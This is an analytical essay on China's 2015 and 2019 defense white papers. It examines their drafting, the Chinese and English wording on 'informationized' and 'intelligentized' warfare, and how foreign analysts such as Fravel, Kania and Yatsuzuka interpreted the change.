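# China's 2015 and 2019 Defense White Papers and Their Language on AI in War

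## What a Chinese defense white paper is

A defense white paper is a public document in which a government explains its defense policy and, in varying detail, the size, cost and purpose of its armed forces. China has published such papers since 1998. *China's Military Strategy*, published on 26 May 2015, told the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to prepare for "informationized local wars", meaning limited wars whose outcome depends on networks, sensors and data links. *China's National Defense in the New Era*, published by the State Council Information Office on 24 July 2019, added that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. "Intelligent" here refers to artificial intelligence, not spying. How much readers can conclude from such a clause depends a good deal on who wrote and approved it.

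### Who writes and clears the papers

The State Council Information Office (SCIO) issues China's defense white papers. It is part of the State Council, the country's cabinet, and publishes white papers on many subjects for readers at home and abroad. It has no authority over the PLA, which serves the Communist Party and takes orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that also sets military strategy. The SCIO therefore depends on others for the papers' content and for permission to publish it.

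The best account of the drafting is *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency* (2010), a US National Defense University study by Kiselycznyk and Saunders. Many authors write each paper. In the years before the study, Senior Colonel Chen Zhou of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, coordinated them. Kiselycznyk and Saunders concluded from interviews and clues in the texts that different organizations draft different chapters. Each service probably writes its own chapter, and the Foreign Ministry's arms control department probably writes the one on arms control. Officials, probably from several agencies, then vet the whole text for security and policy problems.

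That study ends with the paper for 2008, so it is only indirect evidence about the 2015 and 2019 papers. But the drafters Chinese state media named for the later papers came from the same academy. Wen Bing, an academy researcher who helped draft the 2015 paper, explained it in Huang's China Radio International report *中国对军事战略问题的白皮书* (2015). Beijing Review's *Serving Peace and Justice* (2019) names two more academy researchers who helped write the 2019 paper, Zhao Dexi and Chen Yue.

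The USCC's *Highlights from China's New Defense White Paper, "China's Military Strategy"*, a brief by the commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists the CMC, the Ministry of National Defense and the State Council as the bodies that approve a defense white paper. Lin (2020), in *中共之《新時代的中國國防》與其戰略思維*, an article in a Taiwanese military journal, gives the Party a larger role. Lin writes that the State Council cannot settle even a paper's format alone, because the Party leadership has to decide and the PLA's representatives have to be consulted.

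Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army officer and former attaché in Beijing, has read China's defense white papers since the 1990s. In *The 2015 Chinese Defense White Paper on Strategy in Perspective* (2015), he gives the rule of thumb that they mostly add detail to policies the leadership has already announced and do not launch new ones. In *Steady as She Goes* (2019), he adds that the long clearance process can leave mistakes, omissions and contradictions in a paper, and sometimes in its English translation. A sentence about the future of war is therefore unlikely to be one drafter's private opinion, but where the English wording is odd, only the Chinese text can settle what the drafters meant.

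Analysts disagree about how authoritative the white papers are. The USCC calls them China's most authoritative statements on national security, but thinks Beijing uses them mainly for public relations. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Wood (2015), in *Special Issue on 2015 Defense White Paper on Military Strategy*, rank the 2015 paper below the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, a book by scholars at the Academy of Military Science, because they take the white paper's main audience to be foreign. These views can be reconciled, because a white paper publicly commits the Chinese state in a way that a book by military scholars cannot, while the book is probably the better guide to how officers think through a war.

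### The series since 1998

China's defense white papers began as a response to foreign complaints. In the mid-1990s, China's moves in the South China Sea and its missile tests near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 alarmed other countries in the region, which asked for more openness. According to Kiselycznyk and Saunders, Chinese officials first refused, arguing that transparency helps strong states at the expense of weak ones. China then published a paper on arms control in November 1995 and its first defense white paper proper in July 1998. Foreign governments praised both, and China began publishing a paper roughly every two years. Lin points out that no law requires it to do so.

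Papers with 2000, 2002, 2004, 2006, 2008 and 2010 in their titles followed. The 2008 paper came out in January 2009 and the 2010 paper in March 2011. *China Defense White Papers* (Erickson 2019) reproduces the Defense Ministry's overview of the series, which gives each paper a keyword, including "cooperation" for 1998, "serious" for 2000 and "military reform" for 2004. The ministry counts the 2015 paper as the ninth and the 2019 paper as the tenth. Blasko called the 2015 paper the tenth because he included the one from 1995. There is a separate series of white papers on arms control. The SCIO published another of these in November 2025, the first since 2005 according to *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust 2025).

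Most papers in the series are comprehensive, covering the security situation, defense policy, the armed forces, the budget and cooperation with other militaries. The 2013 paper covered only the uses of the armed forces in peace and war, and the 2015 paper only military strategy. The 2019 paper returned to the comprehensive format and was about 27,000 Chinese characters long, compared with about 9,000 in 2015. In *「中國大陸軍事戰略」白皮書之研究*, a study of the 2015 paper, the Taiwanese officer Chen Chin-ping (陳, 2015) reports Chen Zhou's view that single-theme papers are useful because the government can choose their subject, length and timing, and so answer foreign worries promptly and get ahead of public opinion.

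The change of format matters when comparing the two papers. For instance, defense budget figures are missing in 2013 and 2015 and return in 2019 because of the format, not a change in policy. Omissions have misled people before. Blasko recalls that when the 2013 paper left out China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, US nuclear analysts worried, and Chinese counterparts insisted that the policy had not changed. But format alone can hardly explain why the 2015 paper doesn't mention "intelligent warfare", since a paper on military strategy is the most natural place to discuss the nature of modern war.

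China did not publish a defense white paper of the usual kind in 2017, when one was due. Lin attributes the delay to the sweeping reorganization of the PLA that began in late 2015, and probably also to the Party Congress of autumn 2017, which changed the membership of the CMC. No department wanted to commit itself in print until the new structure had settled.

### The two launches and the declared purpose

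When the 2015 white paper was released on 26 May, Defense Ministry spokesman Senior Colonel Yang Yujun briefed reporters and took questions. The ministry presented the paper as the first Chinese white paper devoted to military strategy. A day later, *Paper shows transparency of military* (Zhou, 2015) described the 2013 and 2015 papers together as a step toward openness about both capabilities and intentions. Chinese officials have long distinguished between the two. According to Kiselycznyk and Saunders, they hold that openness about intentions matters more, and that China's peaceful intentions are already clear.

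The second paper was released at a press conference at 10 a.m. on 24 July 2019. *China's New 2019 Defense White Paper* (2019), from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates it to 22 July, and other writers have repeated the error. The mistake probably comes from Xinhua's *China to issue white paper on national defense* (2019), an advance notice that the state news agency published on 22 July.

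The government says in the preface to the 2019 paper that the paper's purpose is "helping the international community better understand China's national defense". Beijing Review reported that at the launch, defense ministry spokesman Wu Qian called the paper's account of world affairs objective and spoke of changes "unseen in a century". Zhao Dexi, one of the drafters, told the magazine that a new passage renouncing hegemony was added to calm countries that believe in a "China threat". China Daily's *New white paper sets stance on Taiwan in clear focus* (2019) led with a harder message from the ministry, that the army would "not hesitate to fight" anyone who tried to separate Taiwan from China.

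Lin suspects that the main aim is to shape the debate about Chinese power, so that foreigners are not the only ones describing it. Lin also sees a domestic audience, since the leadership had to show its own public what the reorganization and the growing budget had achieved. Blasko notes that each paper also sets the lines that Chinese officers repeat when they meet foreigners. The text was therefore written with its effect on readers in mind, though this does not make it false.

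### The guideline, the basic point and the form of war

The *military strategic guideline*, which outsiders cannot read, is the CMC's statement of China's military strategy and underlies the white papers. In an October 2019 commentary for NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, Masaaki Yatsuzuka writes that it typically covers military thinking and strategy, operational doctrine, the organization of units, and training. Every guideline since the early years of the People's Republic has been called "active defense". In the official formula, China stays on the defensive strategically and strikes only after an attack, but its forces may take the offensive in the campaigns and battles that follow.

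The main thing that changes from one version to the next is the *basic point for preparation for military struggle*, which names the kind of war the PLA must be ready to win. The CMC derives it from the security situation and from its judgment of the *form of war* (zhanzheng xingtai), the dominant character of war in a period as shaped by the technology of the time. If the CMC decides that the form of war has changed, the PLA has a reason to buy, organize and train for a different kind of war.

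The 2015 paper, reproduced in Erickson (2015), *State Council Information Office Issues "China's Military Strategy"*, gives a short official history of these changes. In 1993 the basic point became winning local wars under conditions of modern technology, especially high technology. NIDS traces that version to the PLA's study of the American campaign in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2004 the basic point became winning local wars "under conditions of informationization", and in 2015 the wording changed to "informationized local wars".

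A few sentences of this kind are most of what the public gets, because the CMC does not release the guideline itself. A white paper may give the basic point in half a sentence or leave it out. Outsiders therefore look for new phrases in white papers, leaders' speeches and the military press, and use them to infer whether the guideline has changed. Yatsuzuka, for example, noticed that the *People's Liberation Army Daily* and other publications had begun using the phrase "military strategic guideline for a new era" around January 2019, and thought it possible that the CMC had adopted a new guideline at about that time. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel had drawn a similar inference from the 2015 paper. The method is reasonable, but it works only if new wording reflects a new decision.

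### Mechanization, informationization, intelligentization

The PLA divides its modernization into three stages, and the terms for the newer forms of war come from them. Mechanization replaces muscle with engines and armor, such as tanks. Informationization connects the machines through a shared data network, so a tank's crew can see what a drone has spotted beyond the next hill and pass the position to the artillery. Intelligentization lets software make some of the decisions, as with an unmanned vehicle that picks its own route across rough ground.

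All three Chinese terms end in *hua*, roughly "-ization". According to a 2005 PLA study guide quoted by Chen Chin-ping, this ending implies a gradual change that spreads into every part of the force and counts as achieved only once it dominates most of it. By that standard, a few networked tanks or a squadron of smart drones would not be enough to make an army informationized or intelligentized.

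The stages also overlap, and the PLA took on the third before finishing the first two. In 2002 a Party Congress gave it mechanization and informationization as a double task. In 2019 the State Council Information Office wrote that the PLA had yet to complete mechanization and urgently needed to improve its informationization. The office set 2020 as the date for generally achieving mechanization, 2035 for basically completing modernization, and the middle of the century for "world-class forces".

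The history of the second term suggests how long such a change can take. According to Chen Chin-ping, the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen proposed the idea of informationized warfare in 1995. It entered the basic point nine years later, in 2004, and the PLA's General Staff did not turn its communications department into an informationization department until 2011.

The third term, "intelligent warfare", is much newer. According to NIDS, it began to appear in Chinese academic papers and newspapers around 2017. In July of that year, the State Council issued a national plan for artificial intelligence that included its use in command and control, military simulation and defense equipment. On 18 October, Xi Jinping, who leads the Party and chairs the CMC, called for "speeding up development of intelligent military" in his report to the 19th Party Congress. The Chinese phrase behind this clumsy English,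 *jiakuai junshi zhinenghua fazhan*, means speeding up the intelligentization of military affairs.

Discussion inside China picked up quickly after the speech. In December 2017 a commentator in the *People's Liberation Army Daily* warned that other countries had already started, citing American and Russian plans for military robots from 2013 and 2014. In November 2018 Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University defined intelligent warfare as integrated war, based on the Internet of Things, in which forces use intelligent weapons and matching strategies on land, at sea, in air and space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and "intellectual" domains. Wang Peng, a deputy chief of staff in the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, argued in early 2019 that "control of intelligence" would matter in this kind of war as control of the sea and the air had in earlier kinds. These descriptions are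 broad, and Yatsuzuka found it unclear how far the PLA had worked out how intelligent warfare differs from informationized warfare.

The 2019 white paper copied Xi's phrase almost word for word, which fits Blasko's rule that the papers repeat policy already announced. The order to develop military AI was nearly two years old by then, and the paper added to it a judgment about the form of war.

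## What the two papers say

The 2019 paper's judgment that intelligent warfare has begun to appear is only nine characters long in Chinese. It ends a sentence on military technology, right after a clause on informationized warfare that also appears in the 2015 paper. Readers of the official English can't easily see how much of the old text the drafters kept, because the translators of the two papers made different choices. In the table, the Chinese for 2015 comes from Xinhua's bilingual text, *2015国防白皮书双语全文* (2015), and the Chinese for 2019 comes from the version issued by the State Council Information Office.

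| Passage | Chinese | Official English | Literal translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informationized war, 2015 | 战争形态加速向信息化战争演变 | "The form of war is accelerating its evolution to informationization" | The form of war is evolving ever faster toward informationized warfare |
| Informationized war, 2019 | The same | "War is evolving in form towards informationized warfare" | The same |
| Intelligentized war, 2019 only | 智能化战争初现端倪 | "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" | Intelligentized warfare is showing its first signs |
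| Weapons trend, 2015 | 武器装备……智能化……趋势明显 | "smart" weapons "are becoming increasingly sophisticated" | The trend toward intelligentized weapons is clear |
| Weapons trend, 2019 | 武器装备……智能化……趋势更加明显 | "a prevailing trend to develop" weapons that are "intelligent" | The trend toward intelligentized weapons is even clearer |
| Order to the armed forces, 2019 | 加快军事智能化发展 | "speed up the development of intelligent military" | Speed up the intelligentization of military affairs |

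### What the translations change

The clause on informationized war is identical in the Chinese texts of the two papers, but the English translations differ. The 2015 translation keeps the acceleration but changes "informationized warfare" to the vaguer "informationization". The 2019 translation restores "warfare" but omits the acceleration. Someone comparing only the English could conclude that Beijing thought the shift toward informationized warfare had slowed, which the Chinese does not support.

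In the English version of the 2019 paper, "on the horizon" suggests that intelligentized warfare has not yet arrived, but the Chinese idiom, *chuxian duanni*, means that its first signs are already visible. The 2015 paper uses almost the same idiom about weapons in space, with one character changed for a near-synonym. The official English of that passage, as Xinhua reproduced it, is "the first signs of weaponization of outer space have appeared". If the translators had followed that precedent in 2019, the clause would have read "the first signs of intelligentized warfare have appeared". NIDS also took the idiom literally in the Japanese original of its commentary, writing that the beginnings of such warfare "can be seen".

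The difference between the two renderings is modest, since both place intelligentized warfare at a very early stage. But the Chinese wording makes a claim about the present, and the paper gives no examples of the signs it refers to.

The English translations are most misleading on the trend in weapons. Both papers list the same four qualities in the same order: long-range precision, *zhinenghua* (智能化, "intelligentized"), stealth and unmanned operation. The 2019 paper only adds that the trend is "even clearer". But the translators rendered *zhinenghua* as "smart" in 2015 and as "intelligent" in 2019. In English military usage a "smart" weapon is usually just a guided one, such as a laser-guided bomb, while "intelligent" suggests artificial intelligence, so the English seems to record a move from guided weapons to AI weapons. Chinese readers may have understood *zhinenghua* differently by 2019,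 after two years of discussion about military AI, and the 2019 paper names AI in the sentence before the list. "Intelligent" is therefore probably the better translation for that year, but the new English word is poor evidence that the list itself had changed.

The "intelligent military" in the last row, Xi's phrase of 2017, sounds like a type of army, although the Chinese describes a process.

### 2015: a form of war and a plan to match it

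The 2015 paper's clause on informationized war comes in the final paragraph of the first chapter, which surveys China's security situation. The paper builds on this clause in the chapter on strategy. It describes how the basic point had changed since 1993, most recently from local wars "under conditions of informationization" to "informationized local wars", and gives the evolving form of war as one reason for the latest change.

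In Chinese, the 2015 wording differs from the 2004 wording mainly in dropping the words for "under conditions of". In the older wording, information technology is part of the setting in which a local war takes place, while in the newer one it characterizes the war itself. The CMC had changed the basic point, and the 2015 paper says so openly, although the wording changed little. China had also publicly confirmed the 2004 guideline in a white paper, in December of that year, as Fravel (2015) points out in *China's New Military Strategy*.

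*China's Military Strategy*, the 2015 paper, also describes how the PLA intended to fight: with information dominance, precision strikes and joint operations. That means the PLA should know more than the enemy and pass it on faster, hit the most important targets from a distance, and have the army, navy, air force and missile force act as one. The paper calls this "system-vs-system" combat because each side tries to break the network that holds the other side's forces together.

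In Xinhua's text, the chapter on preparing for war lists the tasks that follow from the formula. The PLA is to combine its units into a single force through information systems, improve reconnaissance, early warning and command, and develop medium- and long-range strike weapons. Combat platforms are to "perform independently and in coordination", which most likely describes networked crews that can coordinate without waiting for orders from above. The phrase could be read as an early reference to AI, because the Chinese word translated as "independently", *zizhu*, also means "autonomous" in discussions of robots. But the passage's heading is about information systems, and every measure it lists concerns sensors, links, command or missiles.

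*China's Military Strategy* (2015) adds an emphasis on maritime struggle to the new basic point, and states in its chapter on building the armed forces that the "traditional mentality that land outweighs sea must be abandoned". The navy was to add "open seas protection" to its older task of defending waters near the coast. The same chapter sets informationization goals for individual forces. The air force was to meet the needs of informationized operations, the missile force was to transform itself in that direction, and even the People's Armed Police, which handles internal security, was to train for emergencies "in informationized conditions".

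### 2019: a form of war without a new basic point

The clause on intelligentized warfare also comes near the end of the first chapter, under the heading "Global Military Competition Is Intensifying". The drafters begin with other countries. They accuse the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology and organization, mention Russia's military reform, and add that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India are adjusting their forces. Next come the technologies. Armed forces, they write, are applying five of them at a growing pace:

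- artificial intelligence
- quantum information, which uses quantum physics for computing, communication and measurement
- big data, the analysis of very large collections of data
- cloud computing, in which users draw on shared remote computers
- the Internet of Things, meaning networks of connected sensors and devices

AI comes first in the list, but the 2019 paper does not specify which armies use it or for what. The next sentence still places information technology at the core of new military technology. The passage then covers the trend in weapons, informationized warfare and, in its last nine characters, intelligentized warfare. According to the paper, war in 2019 was still moving toward its informationized form, and the intelligentized form was only beginning to appear. The passage describes developments in the world and does not state that the PLA is preparing for intelligentized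 war.

The second chapter of *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) sets out the "military strategic guideline for a new era". It repeats the formula of active defense and tells the armed forces to adapt to the new strategic competition, to new security needs and to what the official English calls "new developments in modern warfare". The Chinese is closer to "new forms of modern war", and it uses *xingtai*, the second half of the PLA's term for the form of war. The Chinese text therefore connects the guideline to a change in the form of war, but the connection is lost in the English. A statement of the new form and the basic point would belong in this chapter, but it does not specify the form or name any basic point, old or new.

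The 2019 English translation obscures a second term in the same passage. In 2015 the translators used the stiff but exact phrase "preparation for military struggle". In 2019 they wrote "military preparedness", so English readers cannot tell that the Chinese text uses the standard expression, which normally comes with a basic point. The expression returns in the third chapter, in a paragraph on Taiwan, where the PLA is to prepare "with emphasis on the sea". The 2019 paper therefore keeps the maritime priority of 2015, but it omits "informationized local wars".

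The order to speed up the intelligentization of military affairs appears later in the second chapter, in a passage on building the armed forces. It comes after the "integrated development" of mechanization and informationization and before the creation of a modern force structure. The order covers what the PLA should develop, but not how it should fight.

The 2019 Defense White Paper sets goals for 2020, 2035 and the middle of the century. The goals for 2020 were mechanization, major progress in informationization and a large improvement in strategic capabilities. The modernization due by 2035 covers military theory, organization, personnel and weapons, and is to keep pace with the modernization of the country. The Chinese wording for 2035 is a little more cautious than the English, because it says China will "strive" to meet that date. None of the three goals mentions AI or intelligentization.

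### How often the words appear

The Chinese text of the 2019 paper uses *zhinenghua* three times, to describe the trend in weapons, to describe the form of war and in the order to the armed forces. It uses *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, once, in the list of technologies. *Xinxihua* ("informationization") appears seven times, including once in reference to society in general. The English translation introduces the abbreviation "AI" but doesn't use it again outside the list of acronyms.

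*Zhinenghua* appears once in the 2015 paper's survey of the security situation, where it describes the trend in weapons. Neither *zhinenghua* nor *rengong zhineng* appears in the tasks for each service, the passages on space, cyberspace and nuclear forces, or the chapter on preparing for war.

The rise from one use to three means little by itself, because the numbers are tiny and the 2019 text is three times as long as the earlier one. The change in what the word describes matters more. The 2015 paper used *zhinenghua* only for weapons, while the 2019 paper also used it for a kind of war and a direction for the whole military. The descriptions of the individual forces in the 2019 paper's fourth chapter don't use the term. This is only weak evidence that the idea had not yet reached those forces, because the same descriptions also omit *xinxihua*, and that doesn't mean the PLA had lost interest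 in networks.

### Admissions of weakness

Directly after its sentence on intelligentized warfare, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) turns to China's own forces. It claims great progress but says that mechanization was unfinished, with only 17 months left before the deadline, and that informationization was inadequate. It also warns of "technology surprise", meaning that an opponent might suddenly field something the PLA could not counter, and of a widening generation gap in technology.

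At the end of the Chinese paragraph, the government admits that the PLA's modernization still falls far short of both the country's national security needs and the world's most advanced military standards. The translators kept the second admission, writing that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries", but turned the first into a call for "greater efforts".

*China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) also admits, in its fifth chapter, on defense spending, that the PLA lacks sufficient ability to fight modern wars and is still in transition to informationization. It describes a "wide gap" between the budget and China's needs.

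This assessment is unlikely to be neutral, because a government has reason to describe its army as backward if it wants to calm its neighbors or defend a growing budget. The chapter on spending does both, calling the budget moderate and also too small. But the complaint about mechanization is hard to dismiss as modesty for foreign readers, because it concerns a target that the leadership had set for itself and would soon have to report on. Read alongside the sentence on intelligentized warfare, the admissions also suggest that the paper mentions it because better-equipped rivals might reach it first.

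### What the 2019 paper leaves out

The 2019 paper never defines intelligentized warfare. It does not explain how it differs from informationized warfare, how much a machine must decide before the term applies, or what the first signs were. Its list of the PLA's recent advances in military theory includes strategy, joint operations and informationization, but not intelligentized warfare.

They also do not mention any AI program. They list the Type 15 tank, the Type 052D destroyer, the J-20 fighter and the DF-26 ballistic missile as newly in service. The achievement closest to AI is the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, which they cite as an example of successful high-technology research.

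The budget figures don't show spending on military AI either. The government divides defense spending into personnel, training and sustainment, and equipment. Spending on equipment rose from 177 billion yuan in 2010 to 429 billion in 2017, or from 33 to 41 percent of the total. That category covers everything from research and testing to repairs and storage, so any money for military AI would not be listed separately. The 2019 paper's examples of what the extra equipment money bought are aircraft carriers, fighters, missiles and main battle tanks.

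The paper contains no rule on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. It states that China will never use nuclear weapons first and will not use them at all against states that have none, but it makes no comparable promise about AI. The chapter on international cooperation supports new international rules for cyberspace and outer space but leaves out AI. An appendix lists the arms control treaties that China has joined, including the UN convention on certain conventional weapons and its protocols on mines, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under that convention since 2014, but the paper does not mention the talks.

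## How foreign analysts read the wording

M. Taylor Fravel's reading of the 2015 paper is the most careful foreign attempt to infer Chinese strategy from the wording of either paper. It also gives a standard for judging how others interpreted the 2019 clause.

### 2015: a strategy inferred from four characters

Fravel began by explaining that a military strategic guideline identifies the main opponent, the region where war is most likely, the basic point, and a "basic guiding thought", a short formula for how the PLA should conduct operations. The CMC changes the guideline when it concludes that at least one of these has changed. A new basic point in a white paper therefore implies a new guideline, even if nobody outside the PLA has seen it.

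Fravel then needed to show that a few words could matter that much, and he used the 2004 change as the precedent. Jiang Zemin, then chairman of the CMC, introduced that change at a meeting in June 2004 by replacing a single phrase, six months before a white paper made it public.

The 2015 white paper dropped "under conditions of", four characters in Chinese. It also stated that the guideline had been adjusted to fit the form of war and China's security, which suggests the deletion was more than a matter of style. A researcher at the Academy of Military Science told the newspaper *Global Times* that it marked "a qualitative change". The guiding thought also appears to have changed. The 2004 version referred to "integrated operations" and precision strikes, while the 2015 version began with "information dominance" and ended with joint operations.

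To work out when the decision was made, Fravel counted uses of the old and new formulas in the *People's Liberation Army Daily*. The new formula had appeared there only 50 times, 38 of them after mid-August 2014. In the same months the old formula appeared 13 times, never in connection with an official decision. Fravel concluded that the CMC had probably acted in the summer of 2014, and in a later article, *China's "World-Class Military" Ambitions* (2020), gave the month as July.

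Fravel counted this as the ninth change of strategy since 1949 but called it an evolution, unlike the major changes of 1956, 1980 and 1993. The article also predicted new joint commands and a smaller force, and both followed within a few years. These correct predictions support the inference less than they seem to, because the Party had already announced joint command reform and changes to the army's size in November 2013.

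The four-character change was easy to miss. *Strategic Intentions* (2015), a commentary from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, still gives the PLA's main aim in the 2004 wording and describes it as already known. It gives more space to the navy.

Blasko wrote that the 2015 paper's call to stop ranking land above sea turned the PLA's traditional approach "on its head, or at least on its side". The army and the missile force then made up over 70 percent of the PLA's 2.3 million personnel and the navy about 10 percent, so Blasko expected cuts to the army. But he noticed how often the word "gradual" appeared in the paper, and thought the changes would take years and might temporarily reduce combat readiness.

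In the same special issue, edited by Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Wood, the defense analyst Joe McReynolds found little new in the passages on network warfare, although several commentators had seen a new emphasis on cyber power there. The description of space and cyberspace as "commanding heights" repeated the paper published in 2011 almost word for word, and the main difference was that the 2015 paper gave the subject more space. McReynolds called the white paper "a diplomatic document, not a command directive" and warned against reading policy changes into omissions or extra space, but said that new ideas and explicit revisions of older concepts could be meaningful. By that rule, Fravel's four characters deserve attention, as does the 2019 clause on intelligentized warfare, which introduced a new idea to the series.

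### 2019 as a change of course

Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, singled out the clause in The Diplomat on 25 July 2019, within a day of the paper's publication. Kania read it together with the order to speed up the intelligentization of military affairs. In Kania's account, AI and other new technologies would create a new form of war, as information technology had done before, and the PLA was already reorganizing to meet it. The CMC had raised the standing of its Science and Technology Commission and overhauled the Academy of Military Science. The networks the PLA was still building would be the foundation for intelligentization, which Kania called "the next thrust of Chinese military modernization".

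Kania was more cautious about the PLA's strategy than about its direction. In an article for China Brief, *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* (2019), Kania wrote in a footnote that the CMC might revise the guideline "someday" to focus on winning intelligentized wars, which implies that it had not yet done so. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), Kania treated Xi's 2017 speech as authoritative guidance but noted that the CMC had not released any policy or strategy setting out its plans for AI. The PLA's official dictionary had defined an "AI weapon" in 2011 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, but Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition.

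Masaaki Yatsuzuka went further in the NIDS commentary, arguing that the mention alone showed "a certain level of consensus to prepare for intelligent warfare" within the PLA. He also thought the guideline for "a new era", which had replaced the one for "the new situation", "seems to be a military strategy with intelligent warfare in mind". He cited as evidence proposals by PLA officers and the Strategic Support Force, created at the end of 2015, whose duties include testing new technology.

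Yatsuzuka also thought that intelligentization was "already part of reality". China showed a swarm of 67 drones at the Zhuhai air show in 2016 and flew 119 together in 2017. In May 2017, a small Chinese drone entered the airspace around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, and Japan scrambled fighters. These are better examples of unmanned warfare than of AI. Yatsuzuka himself treated replacing remote control with AI as a further step that would make such incidents harder to handle.

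Later research confirmed Yatsuzuka's claim about a new guideline and roughly confirmed its date, but left the link to intelligentized warfare unproven. In *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, Wuthnow and Fravel (2022) used Chinese sources, including a senior official of the CMC's Joint Staff Department, to confirm that China had adopted a new guideline in 2019. They compared the terms used for each of the guideline's components before and after January of that year. Apart from the name, they found no change that would point to a major shift in strategy, and concluded that the new guideline was largely a "rebranding or relabeling" of the one from 2014. All nine earlier strategies had contained at least minor changes of substance. This method would miss any change that appeared only in the unpublished text.

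An older white paper provides a better argument for a change of course. Michael Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, points out in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the 2002 paper said the form of war "is developing in the direction of informationization". A lively debate among Chinese military writers followed and led to the PLA's doctrine of informationized warfare. China changed its "basic point of preparation for military struggle" in 2004. If the pattern holds, the 2019 clause was an early sign of a change that would take several years to reach strategy.

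One precedent is weak evidence, and Dahm's translation of the 2019 sentence is doubtful. The Chinese text describes war as evolving *toward* informationized warfare, in the same words as in 2015, while Dahm takes it to mean that informationized warfare is evolving into something else. Dahm's broader claim, that PLA writers see intelligentized warfare as a highly developed kind of informationized warfare, is more convincing because it rests on a series of articles in the Chinese military press rather than on this sentence.

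Foreign governments soon adopted the new terms. According to Wuthnow and Fravel, the US Defense Department indicated in its 2020 report on Chinese military power, based on remarks by Xi to the CMC, that China had changed its national strategy. In the 2021 edition, the department described "intelligentized warfare" as the PLA's vision of future conflict, with wider use of AI at every level of war. Japan's Defense Ministry has also used the term in its annual white papers to describe China's military modernization. These reports do not independently confirm the first reading, because American and Japanese officials relied largely on the same Chinese texts as everyone else.

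Some later researchers are less cautious than Kania. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites the 2019 paper as an example of "official government guidance" that reflects the leadership's growing interest in intelligentized warfare. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees a "decisive doctrinal turn", but bases this on a 2020 PLA textbook rather than the white paper.

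### 2019 as a description of the world

A more modest interpretation is based on the clause's place in the survey of global military competition and on the absence of a basic point from the 2019 chapter on strategy. The paper's comprehensive format cannot explain that omission, because the 2004 paper was also comprehensive and still confirmed a new basic point.

Specialists also continued to name the old goal after July 2019. In the spring of 2020, Fravel described "winning informatized local wars" ("informatized" is another translation of *xinxihua*) as the PLA's current strategy, and RAND's *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts* (2020) uses the same phrase. Other analysts found little new policy in the 2019 paper as a whole. *Presenting China as a responsible power* (2019), from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, found no major change in defense policy or strategy.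 Andrew Erickson, writing in The National Interest that July, contrasted the "new strategic thinking" of 2015 with the "intensification, implementation, and justification" of 2019, and thought the biggest change might be the tone.

Yatsuzuka was not certain how deeply the PLA had discussed its response to intelligentized warfare, and he described China as following trends set by the United States and Russia. If so, the "first signs" in the white paper may have been signs that Chinese officers saw mainly in other armies. These caveats also weaken his claim about consensus, since officers can agree that a new kind of war is coming and still disagree about how to prepare for it. Two years later, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study by the American research organization CNA, described a continuing debate but expected the PLA to adopt AI and autonomous systems in the meantime.

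The admissions of backwardness also fit this reading, and the PLA's own publications were franker about its weaknesses than the white paper. Blasko, who has collected such criticism for years, wrote a February 2019 article on the PLA's internal discussions. It covered slogans such as the "five incapables", according to which some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. An army with these complaints about its commanders has more urgent problems than AI, but it might also find software that helps commanders decide unusually attractive, so the self-criticism does not settle how much the PLA wanted the technology.

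This second reading is closer to the text than Yatsuzuka's, but it can be overstated. Since the basic point follows from the form of war, any statement about that form also has implications for the basic point. And the order to speed up intelligentization does apply to China's own forces.

### The papers as messages to foreigners

Anthony Cordesman of CSIS paid less attention to military vocabulary. He thought the 2015 paper "blandly reassuring to the point of being vacuous", though Fravel had found a new national strategy in it. He was more interested in the 2019 paper, which he read as Beijing's answer to the 2017 National Security Strategy and the 2018 National Defense Strategy, in which Washington had named China a principal competitor. He thought the paper also responded directly to the 2019 reports on Chinese military power by the Pentagon and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It took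 up their key points and described activities that American officials had called threatening as peaceful.

Cordesman quotes the 2019 paper at length, including the passage on "technology surprise" and the PLA's lag, which he reads as part of a portrayal of Chinese modernization as almost entirely defensive. Neither he nor MERICS mentions the clause on intelligentized warfare. MERICS analysts thought the paper was meant for an international audience and that its extensive detail was intended to give an impression of transparency. IRSEM, the French defense ministry's research institute, judged that the paper only partly achieved greater transparency and showed Beijing's ambition to replace every other account of China's role in the world with a positive one.

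McReynolds came closest to dismissing the technology passages when he wrote in 2015 that, on sensitive subjects, the drafters had chosen their words mainly for their effect on foreigners and not to describe accurately what the PLA was doing. But he did not regard the papers as necessarily deceptive, since China often has an interest in telling foreigners its position. In China Brief, Kania called the 2019 paper an exercise in "signaling and propaganda", and in the 2020 study warned that what China discloses about its weapons could include misdirection, but still thought a careful reading worthwhile.

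Fravel's method is the best answer to stronger doubts about the white papers. It doesn't depend on the drafters being candid, because it checks their phrases against what the PLA writes for its own officers. The army's newspaper had been using "winning informationized local wars" for about nine months before the phrase appeared in the white paper, so it can't have been coined for foreign readers. Wuthnow and Fravel class white papers as authoritative sources because they express the views of the Party or the PLA, and rank them above the writings of PLA research institutes. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Wood rank the two in the opposite order.

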